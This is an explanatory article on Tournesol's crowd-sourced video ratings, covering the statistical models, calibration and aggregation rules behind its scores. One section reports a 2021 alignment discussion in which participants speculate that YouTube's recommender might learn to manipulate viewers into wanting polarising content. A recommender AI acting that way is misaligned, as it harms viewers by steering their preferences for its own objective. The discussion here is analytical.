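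Over about two dozen posts, the number of English videos from the previous twelve months in the group's rankings also fell by more than a fifth, from 2,333 to 1,802, though other parts of the platform may have done better. In May 2026 the Firefox version of the extension had 1,707 users, according to Tournesol's page in the add-on store, and the developers updated it that month. The project was still active but tiny compared with YouTube. Hoang had told VentureBeat in 2022 that a lack of data was by far Tournesol's main limitation.

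### Which videos and which people are missing

More data would help less if it came from the same kinds of people judging the same kinds of videos. Hoang and colleagues thought that contributors mostly rated videos they considered especially worth recommending, which is understandable, since few volunteers want to watch conspiracy theories just to mark them down. But Tournesol also set out to learn what algorithms should stop recommending widely, and a database of admired videos provides little information about that. A decent video may have a low score because it was compared with excellent ones, while the worst videos on the site have no score.

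It is very plausible that contributors tend to choose good videos, but the 2021 data offer only weak, indirect evidence for this. Many videos had no more than three others that beat them on every criterion, which Hoang and colleagues took as a likely sign of this habit. But the count depends only on how videos compare with others in the database, so it could be the same if every video were equally mediocre. Choosing good videos could still contribute through Berkson's paradox, by weakening the correlations between criteria and so making it harder for one video to beat another on all of them. However, the large number of criteria would produce much the same pattern even without this habit.

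The other gap is in who contributes. Hoang and colleagues predicted that young, technology-minded men would be overrepresented, but did not report a survey of their contributors. VentureBeat added that some communities might never hear about the project or might lack a suitable computer.

Who contributes matters because Tournesol asks what should be shown to everyone. A young programmer may be a fair judge of whether an explanation of encryption is correct, but his guess about whether a retired farmer could follow it is less reliable than the farmer's own answer. If nearly all contributors resemble him, they will make similar errors, and collecting more of their answers will make the score look more certain without making it more accurate. Hoang's team hoped to use contributors' demographic details to give underrepresented groups more weight, but this can only work for groups with at least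 some members on the platform.

Language is also a source of imbalance. In 2022 Tournesol offered recommendations in English, French and German. Judging by the count in *Tournesol (English)*, only about a third of the videos were in English in 2024, and most of the others were presumably in French, given the project's origins, so it would be risky to read the global scores as the opinion of YouTube's worldwide audience.

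### Interest from AI alignment researchers

Tournesol's founders, Hoang and colleagues, hoped its data would be useful beyond YouTube, for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue safe and desirable aims. They imagined training language models on such judgements to write text that would be beneficial to spread. They admitted that they didn't yet know how to do this, partly because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. A recommender system that maximised Tournesol scores might promote whatever the scores fail to capture.

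People interested in alignment discussed the project online in 2021. The opening post reported a much bolder claim from Hoang, that YouTube's recommender had a high probability of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most tasks, within about ten years. YouTube had money, an enormous stock of videos to learn from, and a commercial reason to keep improving its predictions. A very capable recommender might learn to change what viewers want instead of just predicting it, for example by drawing them towards polarising videos that make them want more of the same. If this danger is real, a database of what people think YouTube should recommend is a direct attempt to prevent it.

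The most detailed objection was about cost. Running GPT-3, a large language model of the time, cost about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), while video makers earned perhaps 1 to 3 cents each time someone saw an advertisement. One participant suggested that a recommender a hundred times larger would need to bring in about thirty times more revenue to pay for itself. He found it hard to imagine advertisements that good, but became less sure as he worked through the numbers, because GPT-3 was so much better than a predecessor about a hundredth of its size. He didn't know what YouTube's recommender cost to run or how much it earned, so his calculation was rough.

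He also pointed out that YouTube wasn't trying to build AGI, and that a company with the same resources and that explicit goal would probably build it first. The opening post's author agreed. This objection has held up well, since the most capable general-purpose systems of the following years came from projects that set out to build them, not from video recommenders.

Another participant doubted that a recommender would learn to manipulate people. They argued that if engineers train a system to predict past behaviour, changing future behaviour wouldn't improve its predictions, because the past is fixed. The reply was that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, could create an incentive to manipulate. Nobody in the discussion knew whether YouTube's live system worked that way. Others asked whether a system that can't redesign itself or make its own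 videos could be very dangerous.

The opening post also made a more modest argument that doesn't depend on YouTube's future. Researchers who want machines to learn human values need real judgements to test their methods on, including honest mistakes and attempts to cheat. Tournesol could supply these, and the post predicted a dataset of unprecedented scale. That claim was too strong even then, since Moral Machine had already gathered far more comparisons, and nearly as many per person as Tournesol later did. Tournesol's advantage is that people judge real videos they have watched, and its keenest contributors have made hundreds of judgements, enough for researchers to study one person's views in some depth.

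## From slider positions to one person's scores, 2021 to 2024

In 2021, Tournesol's first scoring method applied the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes a plain choice between two items, to slider positions. Leaving the slider in the middle, which meant that two videos deserved about equal exposure, therefore had essentially the same effect as skipping the question. Hoang and colleagues pointed out this flaw themselves when they described the method.

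Let r be the contributor's answer, from −1 (the second video is far better) through 0 (they are equal) to 1 (the first video is far better), and let t be the first video's score minus the second's. The Tournesol papers don't all use the same signs. With these, the 2021 method gave each comparison a penalty, or "loss", of

ln(1 + exp(−r t))

where ln is the natural logarithm, and searched for the scores that made the total loss as small as possible. If r is 1, the loss shrinks as t grows, so the method moves the two scores apart. If r is 0, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the scores are. No choice of scores can reduce it, so the answer has no influence on them.

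The method also mishandled slight preferences. With an answer of 0.2, as with an answer of 1, the loss falls as the scores move further apart, only more slowly. The method therefore treated "slightly better" as weak evidence of a difference of any size, when the contributor meant that the difference was small. Tournesol already had a separate setting for how sure the contributor was. Hoang and colleagues called for a model that would interpret slider positions correctly.

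### A model for graded answers

*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* supplied one two years later, and Tournesol has used it since September 2023. The model starts from the answers a contributor would give if she thought two videos equally good. She wouldn't always put the slider exactly in the middle, so these answers have some spread, which the paper calls the root law and writes as f(r). When one video is better than the other, the model tilts this spread towards it:

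p(r | t) is proportional to f(r) × exp(r t)

The left-hand side is the probability of the answer r when the gap between the scores is t. If t is positive, exp(r t) is larger for answers that favour the first video, so those answers become more likely. If t is zero, exp(r t) is 1 and the answers follow the root law. If the root law allows only two answers, −1 and 1, the model reduces to the classical Bradley-Terry model, apart from a factor of two in the scale of the scores.

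Tournesol uses a uniform root law, under which every slider position is equally likely when two videos are equally good. To get a true probability, one divides by the average of exp(r t) over all positions, which is sinh t / t, where sinh t is half of exp(t) − exp(−t). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Leaving out a constant, it is

ln(sinh t / t) − r t

The first term grows as the scores move apart in either direction, and the second rewards a gap that agrees with the answer. They balance where

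coth t − 1/t = r

Here coth t is (exp(t) + exp(−t)) / (exp(t) − exp(−t)). The left-hand side is also the average answer the model predicts for a gap of t. For a gap of 1 point, that average is about 0.31, or roughly 3 on Tournesol's scale of 10. The chance that the slider ends up anywhere on the better video's side is 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model, so a 1-point lead still gives a 73% chance.

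An answer of 0 now has an effect. It pulls the two scores together, because its loss, ln(sinh t / t), is smallest when t, the difference between the scores, is zero.

### One answer, two scores

An answer at the very end of the slider would still push the scores apart without limit, because coth t − 1/t approaches 1 but never reaches it. The model therefore adds a Gaussian prior, which assumes before any answers come in that scores follow a bell curve around zero. This adds half the square of each score, multiplied by a "prior weight", to the loss. *Solidago* gives Tournesol's prior weight as 0.02, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 points.

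Suppose a new contributor makes a single comparison and moves the slider to 6 out of 10 in favour of the lecture over the animation. The two scores are equally far from zero, at t/2 and −t/2, and the best gap satisfies

coth t − 1/t + 0.01 t = 0.6

The solution is about 2.25, which puts the lecture at 1.12 and the animation at −1.12. Without the prior, the gap would have been 2.40. Other first answers give these gaps:

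| Slider position in favour of the lecture | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 4.13 |
| 9 | 6.18 |
| 10 | 10.0 |

Moving the slider from 9 to 10 widens the gap by nearly 4 points, while moving it from 0 to 1 adds only about 0.3. Positions at the ends of the slider therefore strongly affect the result, and some contributors choose them far more readily than others.

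The prior weight matters most for these extreme answers. With a weight ten times Tournesol's value of 0.02, a first answer of 10 would give a gap of about 3, and with a tenth of 0.02, about 32. According to *Solidago*, the team chose between these settings by looking at the scores each produced on the platform's data. Only videos with many comparisons could reach very high or low scores under the heavier weight, while the team worried that the lighter one could let a single comparison produce an extreme score and amplify noise. This is a sensible way to choose a setting, but it can't establish that 0.02 is the right one.

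The uniform root law is harder to defend as a description of people, because it implies that someone who thinks two videos equally good is as likely to drag the slider to one end as to leave it near the middle. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* also includes a root law under which such answers cluster around the middle. Under that law, the same answer of 6 gives a gap of about 3.8 instead of 2.25, because an answer so far from the middle is stronger evidence of a real difference. For one person, this mostly stretches the scale. The paper leaves open how the scores depend on the root law in general.

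### Adding a third video

With more videos, each answer also affects scores it doesn't directly concern. Suppose the contributor prefers the lecture to the animation by 6, and the animation to the misleading clip, also by 6. The scores come out at 2.12 for the lecture, 0 for the animation and −2.12 for the clip. That puts the lecture 4.24 points above the clip, and the model predicts an average answer of about 7.6 if she compares the two. Her actual answer may be different:

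| Her answer on lecture against clip | Lecture | Animation | Clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison yet | 2.12 | 0 | −2.12 |
| 0 (about equal) | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 |
| 5 in favour of the lecture | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 10 in favour of the lecture | 3.21 | 0 | −3.21 |

If a person says that the lecture and the clip are about equal, the gap between the two scores falls from 4.24 to 1.26. With the 2021 loss, this answer would have had no effect.

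An answer of 5 lowers the lecture's score even though the lecture won. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* proves that, in general, a new comparison raises a video's score only if it favours the video by more than the existing scores predict. The drop makes sense because she had implied that the lecture was far better than the clip and has now said that it is only moderately better. But it may surprise a contributor who expects every win to raise a video's score.

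*Solidago* uses a physical analogy to explain how the answers determine the scores. Each video is a pebble in a valley, and each comparison is a spring between two pebbles. The spring's natural length is the score gap that the answer would produce on its own, which is 2.40 points for an answer of 6 and zero for an answer of 0. The valley represents the prior, which pulls every pebble towards the bottom, at zero. Each video's score is the position where its pebble comes to rest.

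The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl, so only one set of scores minimises it. Any standard minimisation method will find that set quickly, wherever it starts. People who run the calculation on the same answers will therefore get the same scores, which matters because Tournesol publishes its code and invites people to check its results.

### Why a better answer never lowers a score

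Contributors will also expect monotonicity, the guarantee that judging a video more favourably never lowers its score. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* proves that this holds for every root law the model allows. If the contributor changes her answer comparing the lecture and the clip from 5 to 6 and keeps her other answers the same, the lecture's score must go up.

The proof considers a very small change in one answer. A slight shift toward the lecture and away from the clip pushes the lecture's pebble up and the clip's pebble down with equal force. The push on the clip also drags the lecture down a little, through the springs that connect them. The proof has to show that this drag is always weaker than the direct push.

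To do so, it writes the movements of all the pebbles as linear equations, one for each video. In every equation, the number multiplying the video's own movement is larger than all the other numbers combined, because the springs alone would make the two amounts equal and the prior increases the first. Mathematicians call such a system diagonally dominant, and a known result about these systems implies that a push on one pebble moves that pebble further than the same push on any other pebble would. The lecture therefore rises on balance. Larger changes are a series of small ones, so the result holds for them too.

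The original theorem assumed that a contributor compares each pair at most once. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, extended it to repeated comparisons. They also showed that a new comparison can't lower a video's score if it favours that video as strongly as the slider allows. They note that many widely used systems trained on comparisons, including language models, lack this guarantee. A contributor who favours a video and then sees its score fall may stop trusting the system or start answering tactically.

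Even with monotonicity, however, contributors can still gain by answering tactically. If a better answer always raises a video's score, a contributor who wants to promote the lecture should choose 10 whatever she thinks. The theorem protects people who answer honestly from perverse results, but the rule that combines different people's scores has to limit what exaggerators can gain.

### Misclicks and uncertainty

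People using a slider often misclick, so one wrong answer shouldn't distort a contributor's scores too much. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* proves that adding, removing or changing one comparison can move the scores only by a limited amount, as long as the slider has ends. If the root law allows answers of any size, one extreme answer can move the scores by any amount, as it can with an ordinary average.

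At Tournesol's settings the limit is very loose, at about 283 points, measured as the square root of the sum of the squares of all the changes. If a contributor's only comparison flips from one end of the slider to the other, two scores move by 10 points each, or about 14 by the same measure. The theorem therefore shows that the damage is limited, but not that it is small. A contributor's best protection against a misclick is probably to make more comparisons of the same videos.

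A score based on one comparison is also less certain than a score based on twenty. The 2023 paper left open how to estimate this uncertainty, but Tournesol needed some estimate because a contributor's uncertain scores should count for less in the global ones. *Solidago* describes a simple method that holds all the other scores fixed and moves one video's score up or down until the contributor's answers become about 2.7 times less likely. The distance the score moves in each direction is its uncertainty in that direction.

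After the single answer of 6, the lecture's score of 1.12 can fall by 2.8 points or rise by 5.6 before reaching that threshold. The upward uncertainty is larger because an answer near the end of the slider is consistent with a wide range of large score gaps. After an answer of 10, the upward uncertainty is infinite, because raising the lecture's score only makes that answer more likely. More comparisons reduce the uncertainty. It is about 2.7 points each way for a video that has tied with one other, and about 0.8 for a video that has tied with nine others, all with the same score.

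This method can make scores look more certain than they are, because it moves only one video's score at a time. In the example of the fifty physics videos and fifty history videos linked by a single comparison, each physics video has many comparisons with others in its group. Moving its score alone quickly contradicts the contributor's answers, so the method gives it a small uncertainty. But the scores of all fifty physics videos could move together relative to the history videos and contradict only one answer.

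The estimate also does not account for whether a contributor's answers agree with one another. Suppose one person says that the lecture, the animation and the clip are all equally good. Another contradicts herself by preferring the lecture to the animation, the animation to the clip, and the clip to the lecture, by 6 each time. For a given set of compared pairs, the loss depends only on the total of each video's answers, and all these totals are zero for both people. Both therefore get three scores of zero with the same uncertainty.

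### Tests on simulated answers

*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* tests the method on simulated data. The researchers gave 500 items true scores drawn from a bell curve, generated slider answers from the model, and measured how closely the estimated scores matched the true ones. They ran three experiments, each ten times with different random numbers.

The first varied the share of pairs that were compared, which strongly affected accuracy. The second varied the number of slider positions that the scoring formula accounted for. As that number grew, errors shrank and approached those of a formula for a continuous slider. Tournesol chose 21 positions, from −10 to 10, as a compromise between finer answers and a manageable number of options.

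The researchers took this result as a reason to use a formula that matches the number of positions, but the loss in *Solidago* still treats the slider as continuous. With the 21-position formula, a first answer of 10 would give a gap of about 8 points instead of 10.

The third experiment varied the strength of the prior. A weak prior gave slightly smaller errors than no prior, so the prior seems to improve accuracy as well as keeping the scores finite. The researchers suggest, but do not prove, that the best prior has the same spread as the true scores.

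These experiments show that the method can recover scores when people answer as the model assumes, but not whether people do answer that way. According to the paper, the simulated data are not realistic. The data were also much denser than Tournesol's. In the second and third experiments, about a fifth of all pairs were compared, or roughly 100 comparisons per item. The keen user who had made about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos had covered only 2.5% of her possible pairs, an average of five comparisons per video.

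Even a perfect fit to a contributor's answers would give no information about the videos she hasn't compared. Fageot and colleagues note that such a video gets a score of exactly zero, since no comparison pulls its score away from zero. Zero is also the average score of the videos she has compared, because every comparison pushes one score up as hard as it pushes the other down. If she compares only videos she admires, a video she has never seen therefore gets the same score as the average of those she admires.

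## Combining many people's scores into one, 2021 to 2024

Tournesol fits a separate model to each contributor's comparisons of videos, then combines the results into scores for the whole community. It would be easier to fit a single Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons, ignoring who made them.

Suppose five people each compare every pair among the lecture, the animation and the misleading clip. Three of them rank the lecture first, the animation second and the clip last. The other two rank the animation first, the clip second and the lecture last. A single model fitted to all fifteen answers puts the animation about 0.3 points above the lecture. It therefore predicts that 58% of answers will favour the animation, although 60% of these people chose the lecture.

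This happens because the animation wins seven of its ten comparisons and the lecture only six. When people compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model orders the options by their total number of wins, which gives the same order as the Borda rule from the Pittsburgh food study. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that models trained on pooled comparisons behave this way when people want different things and the model can't tell them apart. The paper is mainly about training language models, whose developers often pool answers without meaning to choose a voting rule.

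The animation isn't an absurd winner, since nobody puts it last. The trouble is that the pooled scores don't show that there were two camps, so nobody can try a different rule on them. Individual scores keep that information. With made-up scores for the same five people, the mean and the median (the middle value) pick different winners:

| | Lecture | Animation | Misleading clip |
|---|---|---|---|
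| Each of three people | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Each of two people | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Median | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Pooling can have stranger results when a model computes scores from a list of features, as the driverless-car and food systems did. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that the standard way of fitting such a model to pooled comparisons can rank option B above option A even when every participant prefers A. It can also contradict the majority on some pairs even when a different set of feature weights would agree with the majority on every pair. The proof doesn't directly apply to Tournesol, which gives each video its own score, but it counts against pooling in general.

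A more practical objection to pooling is that it gives every comparison the same weight, so a contributor with 500 comparisons outweighs a hundred people with four each. A few enthusiasts supply most of Tournesol's data, so a pooled score would mostly reflect their opinions.

### Why exaggeration pays under a mean

Suppose five contributors give a video individual scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each wants the global score to be as close as possible to her own. The mean and the median are both 2. If the most enthusiastic contributor claims a score of 14 instead of 4, the mean rises to 4, as she wanted. The least enthusiastic contributor can then bring it down to 0 by claiming −20, which leaves both claimed scores far from what the two contributors think of the video.

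With the median, claiming 14 doesn't change the result, because the middle value is still 2. The enthusiast can change the result only by claiming a score below 2, which moves it away from what she wants. The contributor in the middle already gets the score she wants. Nobody can gain by misreporting, so the median is strategyproof, at least when people are voting on a single number.

The global score is like a ring on a rail that each contributor pulls towards her own score. Under the mean, people pull harder the further away they are, so a contributor can gain extra force by claiming an extreme score. Under the median, everyone pulls equally hard from any distance, and the ring stops where the pulls in the two directions cancel. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) call this principle of equal force "one voter, one unit force" in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*.

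Their paper covers votes on several numbers at once, such as the scores of two videos. With two scores, each vote is a point on a plane, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the votes. Each voter still pulls on the result with one unit of force, but she can now also choose the direction.

That choice means she can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose the other voters disagree widely about the lecture but nearly all agree about the animation. Her vote can then move the lecture's score easily but the animation's hardly at all. If she wants both scores to rise, an honest vote wastes some of her force on the animation. By pretending to care mostly about the lecture, she puts more of her force into the score she can move, and the result can end up closer to her true view.

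El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the geometric median is not strategyproof, meaning that a voter can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. They also proved that with few voters there is no general limit on this gain. With many voters there is a limit, which depends on how much more people disagree in some directions than in others. If they disagree about equally in every direction, lying barely helps. This is reassuring for large and varied electorates, but many Tournesol videos have only a handful of judges.

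### The joint calculation of 2021

Tournesol's first method computed everyone's individual scores and the global scores together, by minimising a single loss with three parts:

total loss = misfit with the comparisons + λ × sum of (w × |individual score − global score|) + νλ × sum of (global score)²

The first part measures how badly the individual scores fit each contributor's own answers, using the 2021 formula for slider positions. The second part ties individual scores to global ones through the absolute difference between them, so each contributor pulls on a video's global score with a constant force w, however far away her own score is. The third part pulls every global score towards zero. Hoang and colleagues set both λ and ν to 1.

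The force w was R ÷ (3 + R), where R was the number of times the contributor had compared the video, so three comparisons gave half of the maximum force and nine gave three quarters. If individual scores don't change, the global score settles where twice its value equals the total upward pull minus the total downward pull, unless it reaches somebody's score first. Adding a contributor with three comparisons can therefore move the global score by up to a quarter of a point, and adding one with thousands can't move it by more than half a point.

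This limit applies to each video separately, so someone who has judged 500 videos influences 500 global scores, while someone who has judged five influences only five. "One voter, one unit force" stops the most active contributors from dictating any one score, but they still have far more influence over the ranking as a whole.

Global scores also influenced individual scores. The software treated global scores as fixed for contributors it hadn't verified. If such a contributor was new and compared two videos with the same global score, w was a quarter for each video after that first comparison. If she put the slider at 70 out of 100, the pull of the global scores kept her individual scores for the two videos equal. They separated only if she went past 75, and at 100 the gap was about 1.1 points.

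Hoang and colleagues had a statistical reason for this. Stein's paradox is the finding that, when someone estimates many quantities from little data, pulling the estimates towards a common reference reduces the total error. A contributor's few answers give little information about her views, and other people's opinions of the videos are a reasonable starting guess. But her scores then partly reflect those opinions, which is awkward because researchers are supposed to use the database to study disagreement.

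The ranking of videos changed noticeably when the team varied λ and ν, which they put down to some videos having far more ratings than others. A stronger pull towards zero stops a video with few judges from scoring highly, and the team planned to weaken it as more people joined. They correctly pointed out that the settings would hardly matter on a platform with many very active contributors, because each global score would then be the median of the individual scores. Tournesol never came close to that situation, with an average of about eleven comparisons per video even in 2024.

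The team had hoped to rely on a strategyproofness theorem from Licchavi, the general framework behind this loss, but conceded that the theorem "does not quite apply" to Tournesol, for two reasons. One is that the theorem requires the first part of the loss to meet a technical condition, roughly that enough honest answers will determine what a contributor thinks, and the formula for slider positions didn't meet it.

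The more important reason was that the theorem assumes people report on each item separately. A Tournesol contributor can only compare the lecture with another video, so any answer that raises the lecture's score lowers the other video's. She can choose which video to compare it with, and if she also wants to lower the animation's score, one dishonest comparison can do both. The limit on each contributor's influence still caps the damage to each global score, but Hoang and colleagues claimed only that it suggests "a reasonable amount of strategyproofness" and left measuring that amount to later research.

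### Putting people on the same scale

Giving each contributor equal force is fair only if a score of 2 means roughly the same thing from everyone. The two contributors with opposite slider habits in the 2021 data were an early sign that it doesn't. Hoang and colleagues suggested adjusting the model to each contributor's habits but did not yet know how.

A small invented example shows how much harm this can do even when people agree completely. A cautious contributor has scored videos A, B and C, and a bold one has scored B, C, D and E. They agree on everything that they have both judged, but the bold contributor's scores are four times as spread out:

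| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious contributor | 1 | 0 | −1 | | |
| Bold contributor | | 8 | 4 | 0 | −12 |
| Mean of the raw scores | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | −12 |
| Mean after giving both the same range | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Mean on a common scale | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −5 |

A has only the third-highest raw mean, although the only person who judged it liked it best. Rescaling each person's scores separately, so that their best video gets 1 and their worst gets −1, fixes this but puts D above C. The only person who judged both preferred C. C ranks below D because the cautious contributor had only seen C next to better videos.

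Researchers at EPFL and Tournesol devised a voting method called Mehestan for cases where each voter scores only a small share of the options and everyone uses a different scale. They proved that no way of adjusting each person's scores separately and then taking the median can always recover a ranking on which all the voters agree. Each person's scores therefore have to be adjusted by comparing them with other people's.

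Mehestan does this in three steps:

1. For any two contributors, the software looks for videos that both have scored. It takes the gap between two such videos in one person's scores and divides it by the gap in the other's. In the example, B and C are 1 point apart for the cautious contributor and 4 points apart for the bold one.
2. It combines these ratios into one multiplier for each contributor. Taking the cautious contributor as the reference, the bold one gets a multiplier of a quarter, and her scores become 2, 1, 0 and −3.
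3. It then compares the levels. On B and on C, the bold contributor's rescaled scores are 2 points higher than the cautious contributor's, so the software subtracts 2 from all of them. They become 0, −1, −2 and −5.

The two contributors now give B and C identical scores, and the combined order is A, B, C, D, E, as both believed. In practice, each person's scores are adjusted using those of many others, not a single reference contributor, and the others' ratios will disagree.

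The adjustment also needs protection, because a dishonest contributor could attack it without saying anything suspicious about a particular video. She might report tiny gaps between all her videos, which would make everyone else's gaps look large and shrink their scores. To limit such attacks, Mehestan finds a kind of median of the ratios, pulls any ratio beyond a maximum distance from the median back to that distance, and then takes the average. The maximum distance grows with the number of voters, so in a large group of honest people the method changes none of the ratios and the average is exact.

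The designers proved that no voter can have more than a small effect on any option's score, and that the designer can choose how small. They also proved that the method will recover a ranking on which everyone agrees, even when each voter has scored few options and the scales differ greatly, as long as voters have scored enough of the same options to be compared. Strengthening the first guarantee weakens the second, because limiting a voter's influence also limits what she can contribute to calibration. The method therefore needs enough voters with overlapping lists.

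Mehestan treats a difference in spread as a difference in style, as any method of this kind must. Suppose one contributor thinks most explainers are about equally useful, while another thinks the good ones are far better than the bad ones. Their scores will look just like those of the cautious and the bold contributor, and the software will stretch the first person's mild preferences until they match the second person's strong ones. This seems better than giving extra influence to people who like dragging sliders to the end, but it means a global score can't reflect how much more one person cares than another.

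### A hundred calibrating contributors

By late 2022 Tournesol had replaced the joint calculation with a series of separate steps. That year, Hoang and colleagues described a design in which the software first gives contributors voting rights, then turns each person's comparisons into scores, then puts these scores on a common scale with an adaptation of Mehestan, and finally combines them. Each contributor's scores are therefore first calculated from her own comparisons alone. Other people's answers affect how her scores are scaled, but they no longer move her score for a particular video towards theirs.

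Tournesol's *Pipeline*, a reference page for the scoring software, lists the standard settings. The software chooses up to 100 of the most active contributors as calibrators. They must meet a minimum level of activity, and their private judgements count half as much towards it. The software first puts the calibrators' scores on a common scale, then fits everyone else's scores to that scale.

This saves a great deal of computing. Ten thousand users make about 50 million pairs, and the software would have to check each one for shared videos. With 100 calibrating contributors, it has to check only about a million. These contributors are also the people most likely to have judged the same videos as a newcomer, which makes her scale easier to estimate.

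The drawback is that a small, self-selected group sets the scale for the whole platform. This gives their opinions of individual videos no extra weight, and it can't reverse another person's ranking, since stretching and shifting a set of scores doesn't change their order. But if the group has mostly judged French science videos, a contributor who watches English cookery videos will share few titles with them, and the software will have little evidence for how to stretch and shift her scores.

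### What zero should mean

A common scale still needs a sensible zero. Each contributor's model sets zero at the average of the videos they have compared, which tend to be videos they admire. The final step then pulls a video's global score towards zero when few people have judged it. Without a correction, a video that hardly anyone has seen would therefore score about the same as the average admired video.

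Tournesol therefore shifts all the scores by the same amount, so that about 15% of them fall below zero. Zero now stands for a random video on YouTube, so this assumes that about 15% of the videos people rate are worse than a random one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the shift moves the average rated video from zero to about one standard deviation above it.

This correction is surely in the right direction, but nobody seems to have measured the 15%. If the true share were 30%, the average rated video should be only half a standard deviation above zero. One could test the figure by asking contributors to compare randomly chosen YouTube videos with ones already in the database, though most people would find this dull.

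The shift doesn't change the order of two videos that have hundreds of judges each, because both scores move by the same amount, but it matters a lot for videos with few judges. Before the shift, having few judges helps a below-average video, because the pull towards zero raises its score. After the shift, most rated videos are above zero, so the same pull keeps their scores low until more people have judged them.

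In another step, the software rescales the scores so that about nine in ten lie within 1 point of the median. A score of 2 on this final scale is therefore a very strong judgement.

### A median that one vote can't swing

The last step combines the scores that different contributors give the same video. An ordinary median would resist exaggeration but could still be very unstable. If only one person has judged a video, the median is that person's score. Even with many judges, one changed score can move the median a long way. If six people give a video +2 and five give it −2, the median is +2. If one of the six switches to −2, the median falls to −2.

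Tournesol avoids this by adding a pull towards zero that gets stronger as the score moves away from it. In its simplest form, which the researchers call a quadratically regularised median, the global score satisfies

10 × global score = votes above it − votes below it

where each contributor counts as her voting right, up to one full vote. If the balance would carry the score past someone's vote, it stops there. In the case of the eleven people, the global score is now 0.1 before the switch and −0.1 after it.

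The number 10 comes from a setting of 0.1 for what the team calls Lipschitz resilience, a fixed limit on how far a result can move per unit of voting right. Adding one full vote changes the right-hand side by at most 1, so it changes the global score by at most 0.1, whatever the vote says. Someone who switches from one side to the other can move it by 0.2. (The scaling steps have the same setting of 0.1, because a contributor could otherwise get around the limit by distorting other people's scales.)

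This stability makes the scores slow to respond. If everyone who judges a video gives it +2, the global score reaches 0.5 with five full votes, 1 with ten, and 2 only with twenty. A global score therefore depends on both how good people think a video is and how many people have judged it, so an excellent video that only five people have judged can't outscore a good one that many people have judged.

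Uncertain scores also count for less. A contributor who has made only one comparison, with the slider at 6 in favour of the lecture, would pull a global score of zero upwards with about 37% of the force of a full vote. Her influence would move closer to a full vote as she made more comparisons that confirmed her opinion.

### From the median to the 20% mark

A median needs only a bare majority. Tournesol wanted videos that nearly everyone would be content to see recommended, so it moved from the middle of the votes to a point near the bottom. Tournesol gives the standard setting as a quantile of 0.2, the score that 20% of the votes fall below and 80% lie above. To get there, the software lets each vote above the global score pull with only a quarter of the force of a vote below it:

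10 × global score = ¼ × votes above it − votes below it

The quarter is 0.2 divided by 0.8. With many votes, the pull towards zero becomes negligible, and the two sides balance when four votes lie above for every one below.

Suppose seven people give video X a score of +2 and three give it −2, while all ten give video Y +0.3. Everyone has a full vote and no score is uncertain. For X, the seven higher scores each pull upwards with a force of 0.25, for a total of 1.75, and the three lower scores each pull downwards with a force of 1, for a total of 3. The net pull is −1.25, so X's global score is −0.125. For Y, all ten votes pull upwards with a total force of 2.5, so its global score is 0.25.

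| | Mean | Regularised median | Regularised 0.2 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video X: seven votes of +2, three of −2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.125 |
| Video Y: ten votes of +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

X ranks above Y under the first two rules but below it under the one Tournesol uses. Finally, the software maps the global scores to a range from −100 to 100 for display, where X would appear at about −12 and Y at about 24.

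The gap widens as more people vote. If 160 people judge X and split in the same proportions, its global score falls to −2, the score given by the 30% who dislike it. Y rises to 0.3 with the twelfth vote and stays there. In the example with five people and three videos, the rule also favours the animation, which nobody ranked last, over the lecture, which the majority preferred. The pooled model picked the same winner, but nobody had decided that it should favour consensus. Tournesol made that choice here, and anyone who disagrees can apply a different rule to the public individual scores.

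### What a minority gains and loses

The case for this rule is clear if X is a comedy sketch mocking immigrants that seven people find hilarious and three, all immigrants, find degrading. A platform deciding what to recommend to everyone has good reason to give the objections more weight than the enjoyment, particularly when there are thousands of other funny videos to recommend.

Suppose that X is an accurate documentary about the health effects of a pesticide, and that the three people who marked it down sell the pesticide. The individual scores are unchanged, so the global score is too. Any group with more than a fifth of the votes can keep a video's score below zero, whatever its reasons. Contested subjects are often the ones on which people most need reliable information, but a rule that favours agreement will tend to rank an uncontroversial video about octopuses above a video on a contested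 subject.

A minority that wants to promote something is in a weaker position. Suppose three of ten contributors have a rare disease and think a video about its early symptoms is extremely important, so they give it +5. The other seven see little use in it and give it −0.2. The mean would be 1.36. The regularised median and the 0.2 quantile are both −0.2, and would stay there even if the three patients had given +50. If the seven had not voted, the video would have scored 0.075.

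Making exaggeration useless also means ignoring how strongly the patients feel. The software can't distinguish an honest +5 from a dishonest one, so a rule that gave extra weight to one would give it to both. The patients can still try to persuade others outside the platform, but under the 0.2 quantile they need to win over about four fifths of the voters, compared with half under a median. Early warnings, including some that turn out to be right, often start with much less support than that.

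The significance of 80% agreement also depends on how alike the voters are. The quantile reflects how many people object, but not whether the supporters usually disagree with one another. Bridging uses that extra information by ranking content higher when people who usually disagree both approve of it.

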